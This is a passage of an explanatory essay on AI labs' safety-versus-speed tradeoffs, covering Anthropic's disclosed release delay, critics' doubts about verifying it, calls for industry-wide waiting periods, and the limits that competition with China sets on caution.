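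Some of that work also protects the company's position. The sceptical blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it attributed to protecting its models from theft. Stopping rivals from stealing its models defends Anthropic's lead, so this part of the delay gives up little relative position.

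The post's main complaint is that outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original starting date, and it alone will decide when its precautions are sufficient. Meanwhile, it released new models in September and November. The blogger accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. This is the tradeoff described in the arms race models, and Anthropic had a legal duty to be accurate when it gave the warning.

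OpenAI wants industry-wide standards so that companies that test for longer don't lose out to faster ones, and Amodei wants American law to impose waiting periods on every frontier laboratory. Like the hockey players who skated without helmets but voted for a helmet rule, they are asking for a restriction that would put them at a disadvantage if they adopted it alone. The comparison is slightly generous, because established companies may also welcome rules that burden newcomers. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators.

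Amodei also thinks companies can compete on safety. In his second essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then usually became more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens, but argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front for it to work, which encourages the others to race too. The effect also depends on what customers and recruits reward, and the Department of War has told its suppliers that it will reward fast delivery.

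Foreign rivals limit how far this caution can go. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He quotes Amodei, who answers calls for a full pause by saying that authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI. A six-week delay may shrink Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but Amodei would need assurance about China to accept a delay of several years, and the November summit did not provide it.
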